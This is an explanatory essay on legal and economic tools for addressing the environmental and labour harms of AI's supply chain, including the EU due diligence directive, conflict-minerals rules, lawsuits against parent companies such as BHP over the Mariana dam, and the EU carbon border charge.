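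Regulators will be able to fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide revenue, a maximum that the European Commission says is for the most serious violations. For a company with revenue of €200 billion, that would be €6 billion. A fine that large should influence a board's decisions, but the money would go to a government rather than to the people harmed by pollution. The amendments removed the original directive's common EU rule on when victims could claim damages, so victims now depend on each member state's own law.

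### How much of AI's supply chain it would reach

Amazon, Microsoft and Google earn far more than €1.5 billion a year in Europe, so the directive will apply to them, but not directly to the small French start-ups that buy much of Madagascar's data work.

| Source of harm | Does the directive cover it? | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| The company's own data centre | Yes | The harm must be on the directive's list |
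| Chip factory | Yes, as a supplier | The company may deal with worse risks first |
| Cobalt mine | Yes, even several suppliers away | The company may never find out which mine it was |
| Data-work contractor | Very probably, because the contractor helps to develop the service | The company must limit its requests for information |
| Dealer who buys old servers and exports them | Probably not | Among the companies that handle its products afterwards, only those that distribute, transport or store them for it count |

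The gap between the law and its likely effect is widest at the mine. Because refiners mix ore from many sources, a cloud company might learn that Congolese cobalt is risky without learning which village's stream its own supplier polluted. If two areas seem equally risky, the company may start with the one that involves its direct suppliers. It is also not punished for harm that it failed to find despite taking appropriate steps. A company could therefore comply fully without ever learning about the polluted stream.

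Data work is easier to check because the contractor is often a direct supplier. The AI company also usually knows what the workers will have to watch, since it chose the material. After the Kenyan lawsuits, a company that buys content moderation could hardly claim that it could not have foreseen the risk of trauma.

Before the EU settled the directive's text, the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre called for it to cover the use and disposal of technology too. The final version does this only in part. A cloud company would be responsible if it illegally shipped hazardous servers abroad itself, because the directive's list includes the main Basel Convention rules. It probably would not be responsible if it sold the servers to a broker who then shipped them.

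### The American rule on conflict minerals

A company can also deal with a risky supplier by buying elsewhere, and an older American law shows how this can harm the people the law was meant to protect. In 2010, Congress passed a provision on tin, tantalum, tungsten and gold, whose sale was helping to finance armed groups in eastern Congo. Servers contain tin in their solder and often tantalum in their capacitors. Companies that report to the American stock-market regulator must find out whether any of these minerals in their products came from Congo or its neighbours and, if so, investigate the source and publish their findings.

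The law still allowed companies to buy Congolese minerals, but the simplest way to report a clean supply chain was to avoid the region. In 2011 many smelters stopped buying uncertified ore. Hardly any Congolese mine was certified, so small-scale miners lost most of their customers.

In *Unintended Consequences of Sanctions for Human Rights* (2016), the economists Dominic Parker, Jeremy Foltz and David Elsea compared changes in infant deaths in villages near the affected mines with changes elsewhere. By their most cautious estimate, the policy raised deaths in the first year of life near the mines from about 60 to 146 per 1,000 births. They found some evidence that mothers there had used less health care, which suggests families could no longer afford it.

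The Congolese government's suspension of mining in the east from September 2010 to March 2011 may have caused part of this harm. The American law was probably one reason for the suspension, and researchers cannot easily separate the effects of the two. Even if the law's true effect was half the size of this increase, it would still be a serious warning.

The rule does not seem to have reduced violence either. Parker and Bryan Vadheim found in 2017 that armed groups looted civilians more often after the rule, and that fighting shifted towards gold mines. A group that taxes a working mine has some reason to leave the miners alone. If the mine closes, the group may rob them instead, or move to gold, which is much easier to smuggle than tin ore. In 2024 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found no evidence that the rule had reduced violence in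 eastern Congo.

The EU directive partly addresses this problem. A company may suspend a supplier only as a last resort, and must first consider whether leaving would do much more harm than staying, in which case it does not have to suspend. If it does suspend, it must give reasonable notice and try to limit the damage. But a battery maker can still avoid Congolese suppliers altogether by choosing Australian cobalt from the start. A rule that credited companies for improving a risky mine would give them a better reason to stay.

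### Suing the parent company

Supply-chain laws rely on regulators to act, but people harmed by a foreign subsidiary can sometimes sue the parent company in its home country. Several of the leading cases come from England. In *Vedanta* (2019), the UK Supreme Court let about 1,800 Zambian villagers sue a British mining company over pollution from its subsidiary's copper mine. A parent company that takes over, supervises or advises on the harmful activity may owe a duty of care to people living nearby, though owning the subsidiary is not enough by itself. Vedanta had published reports describing its oversight of the mine's environmental standards.

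The court thought Zambia was the natural place for the trial, but it allowed the case in England because the villagers could not pay for lawyers, Zambia did not permit no-win, no-fee agreements, and few local firms could handle a claim of that size. Vedanta settled in 2021 without admitting liability.

In *Okpabi* (2021), the same court let more than 40,000 people from the Niger delta proceed against Shell over oil leaks. The lower courts had stopped the claim after weighing the evidence too early, before the claimants could see Shell's internal documents. The Supreme Court said that general control of a subsidiary was only a starting point, and that the claim depended on how far Shell had shared in managing the pipelines. Awkwardly, this makes a parent company that leaves safety entirely to its subsidiary harder to sue than one that gets involved.

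The English case over the Mariana dam has gone furthest. The dam, in south-eastern Brazil, held waste from an iron mine owned by a joint venture of BHP and the Brazilian company Vale. It collapsed in 2015, killing 19 people and polluting more than 600 kilometres of the Doce river basin. In November 2025 the High Court in London held BHP liable. On 6 May 2026 the Court of Appeal refused BHP permission to appeal, according to Solicitors Journal's *Município de Mariana v BHP*. A trial on damages will follow in 2027 and 2028, at least 12 years after the collapse.

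Insurance Journal's *BHP Refused Permission to Appeal UK Judgment Over 2015 Brazil Dam Collapse* (2026) puts the potential value of the lawsuit at tens of billions of pounds. Legal costs have already passed £300 million, or about £500 for each of the more than 600,000 claimants. Outside investors paid for the claimants' case and will expect a return, so they would be much less likely to finance a claim by one village whose stream a mine had ruined.

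The Mariana ruling also depends on Brazilian law, because English courts usually apply the law of the place where the damage occurred. Brazil makes polluters liable even if they were not careless, and the judge held BHP liable on this basis as an indirect polluter, though she also found it at fault. A Congolese claimant would normally have to rely on Congolese law. Under the EU's amendments, member states no longer have to apply their own liability rules when foreign law would otherwise govern a claim.

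### Claims against a company that only buys

In a claim like *Vedanta*, claimants have to persuade the court to hear the case, then prove that the parent company was involved enough in the activity to owe them a duty of care, that it was careless and that its carelessness caused their loss. Most AI companies own neither mines nor data-work firms, which makes a duty of care much harder to prove. Under English law, a company that hires an independent contractor is generally not liable for the contractor's negligence. The claimant has to show that the company itself was at fault, for example because it controlled the dangerous part of the work or chose a contractor it knew to be unfit.

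English courts have let a few such claims go ahead. In December 2024 the Court of Appeal allowed migrant workers from a Malaysian factory to sue Dyson in England over alleged forced labour, although the factory belonged to an independent supplier. The court decided only where the trial should take place, not whether Dyson was liable. A data worker might have a fairly good argument that an AI company was liable if it had chosen the videos, written the instructions and set the pace. The Kenyan judge who called Meta the moderators' "true employer" relied partly on similar facts.

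A villager near a cobalt mine would have a much weaker case, because a cloud company that buys batteries has no say in how the mine handles its waste. Families of children killed or injured in Congolese cobalt mines sued Apple, Microsoft, Google's owner and two other companies in the United States under a law against forced labour. In 2024 a federal appeals court rejected the claim, holding that buying cobalt through a global supply chain was not taking part in a venture with the mines.

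### The EU's charge on an imported tonne of steel

Unlike suits and supplier checks, a border charge doesn't require anyone to connect a company with a particular harm, because it is based on the emissions from making a product, whoever they damage. Since January 2026 the EU has applied such a charge, the Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism, to imports of iron and steel, aluminium, cement, fertilisers, hydrogen and electricity. It is meant to prevent a pollution haven effect, in which companies avoid the EU's carbon price by moving production to countries with weaker climate rules.

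Importers must buy a certificate for each tonne of carbon dioxide they have to cover. The European Commission's *Price of CBAM certificates* gives a price of €75.36 for imports in the first quarter of 2026, the average auction price of EU emission permits. EU steelmakers still get most of their permits free, so importers get a similar deduction. *EU Steelmaking* (2026), a brief by the climate think tank Sandbag, calculates the charge for a tonne of Chinese steel.

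| | With the mill's actual emissions | With the EU's default values |
|---|---|---|
| CO2 from making the steel | 1.84 tonnes | 3.49 tonnes |
| Deduction in 2026 | 1.14 tonnes | 1.34 tonnes |
| CO2 the importer pays for | 0.70 tonnes | 2.15 tonnes |
| Charge at €75.36 a tonne of CO2 | €53 | €162 |

The default values apply when the mill has no verified data, and the EU sets them high so that mills will measure their emissions. The charge will rise as the deduction shrinks to zero by 2034. Without the deduction, and at the same carbon price, the importer would pay a charge of €139 on the tonne of steel in the first column. The carbon price has already risen to €82.32 for the third quarter of 2026, as Crane reported in *SKDM’de üçüncü çeyrek fiyatı 82,32 euro* (2026).

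### Why computing escapes the charge

The EU identifies the products it charges for by their customs codes. Computing has no customs code, because a chatbot's answer arrives over the internet and doesn't go through customs. As a result, an importer may owe about 8 cents for a kilowatt-hour that a coal-fired power station in Serbia sends to Hungary by cable, but there is no charge if a Serbian data centre uses the same kilowatt-hour to answer a question from Hungary.

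The planned changes would not close this gap. *EU industrial emissions fall as Commission outlines proposed CBAM extension* (Silva, 2026) describes a proposal to extend the border charge to 180 more products made from steel and aluminium. Even if the EU charged for imported servers, the charge would cover the emissions from making them, not the emissions from running them.

To extend its border charge to computing, the EU would need a company it could charge. It could make foreign cloud companies register and pay, as Kenya does with its tax on digital services. It would also have to count emissions from the electricity a data centre buys. EUROMETAL's *Provisional CBAM benchmarks show high costs on defaults* explains that the charge on steel currently covers only emissions from production itself. A similar limit for computing would leave out nearly all of a data centre's emissions.

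The cloud company would then have to report where it did the work for European customers and how much electricity that took. A 100-megawatt data centre in Indonesia causes about 600,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions a year. If a third of its work were for customers in the EU, the charge at €82.32 a tonne would be about €16 million. Data centres inside the EU already pay for carbon through their electricity bills, so the charge would make carbon costs more equal between the two.

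Training complicates the calculation, because a company may train a model in one country and run it in several others. The steel rules add the emissions from making certain materials to those of the finished product, and the EU could likewise add a share of a model's training emissions to each year's use. But nobody knows in advance how long people will use a model, so the shares would be somewhat arbitrary.

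Avoidance would be the larger problem. Sandbag points out that the steel charge rewards a foreign producer for sending its cleanest goods to Europe, even if the rest of its production stays dirty. A cloud company could do the same much more easily than a steelmaker, by serving European customers from its data centres in Norway and everyone else from coal-powered ones. Its European bill would fall while its total emissions stayed the same. Even a charge that worked would cover only carbon dioxide, not drained rivers or the other pollutants in diesel generators' exhaust.

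### Poorer exporters' objection

Governments of poorer countries object that border charges make them pay for a climate problem that richer countries mostly caused. Riddell and Bonnet (2026), in *Navigating the European Union's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism*, calculate that a Vietnamese exporter of coated steel without verified data faces the equivalent of a 12 to 22 per cent tariff. OPIS's *Provisional CBAM Calculation Values Pass Committee Vote* describes a cargo of Indian steel, sold at about €430 a tonne, that could be charged €270 a tonne on default emissions values. Measuring and verifying emissions also costs money, and a small mill has fewer tonnes to spread that cost over.

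The effect on whole economies is smaller. Only 0.7 per cent of Vietnam's exports are products that the charge covers. S&P Global reported in May 2026 that people in the steel trade saw the EU's import quotas as a more immediate limit on Asian exports than the charge.

Critics also suspect the EU of protecting its own steelmakers, and Sandbag's figures partly support them. In 2026, an EU producer with an ordinary blast furnace pays about €5 for the carbon in a tonne of steel, compared with €53 for a tonne of Chinese steel. About €41 of the difference reflects the Chinese steel's higher emissions. The other €7 comes from a less generous deduction, which does look like protection.

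The EU could answer much of the objection by returning the revenue. If it sent the €53 to the exporting country's government to spend on cleaner power or furnaces, the country would get the money back and the mill would still have a reason to cut its emissions. Paying the money straight back to the mill would remove that reason. So far the European Commission has proposed putting most of the revenue into the EU's own budget.

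An exporting country can already keep some of the money by pricing carbon itself. *EU sets rules for deducting third-country carbon costs under CBAM* (Haas, 2026) describes rules that subtract a carbon price paid abroad from the importer's bill. If the mill had paid its own government €30 in carbon tax on the tonne of steel, the importer would owe €23 instead of €53. This works well for a country such as Turkey, whose emissions trading scheme the rules recognise, but is less help to a country that lacks the staff to run a carbon tax.

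This objection applies less to a charge on computing. Europeans probably get most of their foreign computing from the United States, so American companies would pay most of the charge. It would do little harm to poor exporters, but it could well start a trade dispute with the United States.

### Conditions on permits

A host country can set its own terms without waiting for EU law or a London court, because a data centre needs its permission and usually a connection to its grid. In Ohio, the largest electricity company makes new data centres pay for at least 85 per cent of the power they reserve, even if they use less. A developer that reserves 100 megawatts and uses 60 still pays for 85. Without this rule, households could pay for power lines that the data centre turned out not to need.

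Marciniak argues that operators who use scarce water or grid capacity should also reduce their demand when supplies are short and prove that their environmental claims reflect real additions. A company could not then count a wind farm that already existed. Courts can add further conditions, as a Chilean court did when it required Google's assessment to consider climate change.

Publishing the figures would help people outside the host country too. The EU directive requires companies to look for harm using information they can reasonably get. If Mexico published the metered water use of every data centre in Querétaro, a cloud company could not easily overlook the problem, and residents who sued would have better evidence. A poor country can require publication cheaply, although companies may threaten to build somewhere with looser rules.

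### Whether rich countries may set standards abroad

That threat would be weaker if a company had to meet the same minimum standard wherever it built. Neves (2026) defends such laws in *Sustainable AI and the Imperative of Global Distributive Justice*, arguing that a state may regulate companies with a strong enough connection to it, even if the damage occurs elsewhere, because the duty falls on the company and not on the foreign state. Otherwise companies could keep the benefits of AI at home and move the environmental damage to places with weaker rules.

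Some evidence suggests that companies can take higher standards abroad. In a 2024 talk, the economist Joseph Shapiro presented results from *The Carbon Footprint of Multinational Production* (Garcia-Lembergman, Ramondo and colleagues, 2023), which covers multinational firms in 42 host countries. Within the same country and industry, subsidiaries of firms from cleaner home countries emitted less carbon dioxide for the same revenue. This is only a correlation, and those firms may simply have better technology.

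Opponents reply that the host country should decide how much pollution to accept in return for jobs. A rule made in Brussels binds people who cannot vote there. If European companies buy most of a country's ore, a condition on those companies works much like a law for the country's mines. The conflict-minerals rule shows that such conditions can turn out very badly when the lawmakers do not bear the consequences.

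The Mariana case shows that institutions within a host country may disagree about suits brought abroad. The municipality of Mariana is one of the claimants in London. Brazil's mining association argued that such suits violated national sovereignty, and in August 2025 a judge of Brazil's Supreme Court barred local governments from bringing new ones abroad. Yet the English court was enforcing environmental law passed by Brazil's elected legislators, so it is hard to see the case as a foreign power imposing its values.

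The objection that a foreign law infringes the host country's sovereignty is weak when the law enforces rules that the host has already accepted. Much of the EU directive's list comes from treaties that most countries have joined, such as those on forced labour and hazardous waste. The objection is stronger when the host has considered and rejected a standard, such as a wage floor that might send data work elsewhere. It is weakest for carbon dioxide, because a government that accepts a coal-powered data centre cannot accept the resulting warming on behalf of other countries.
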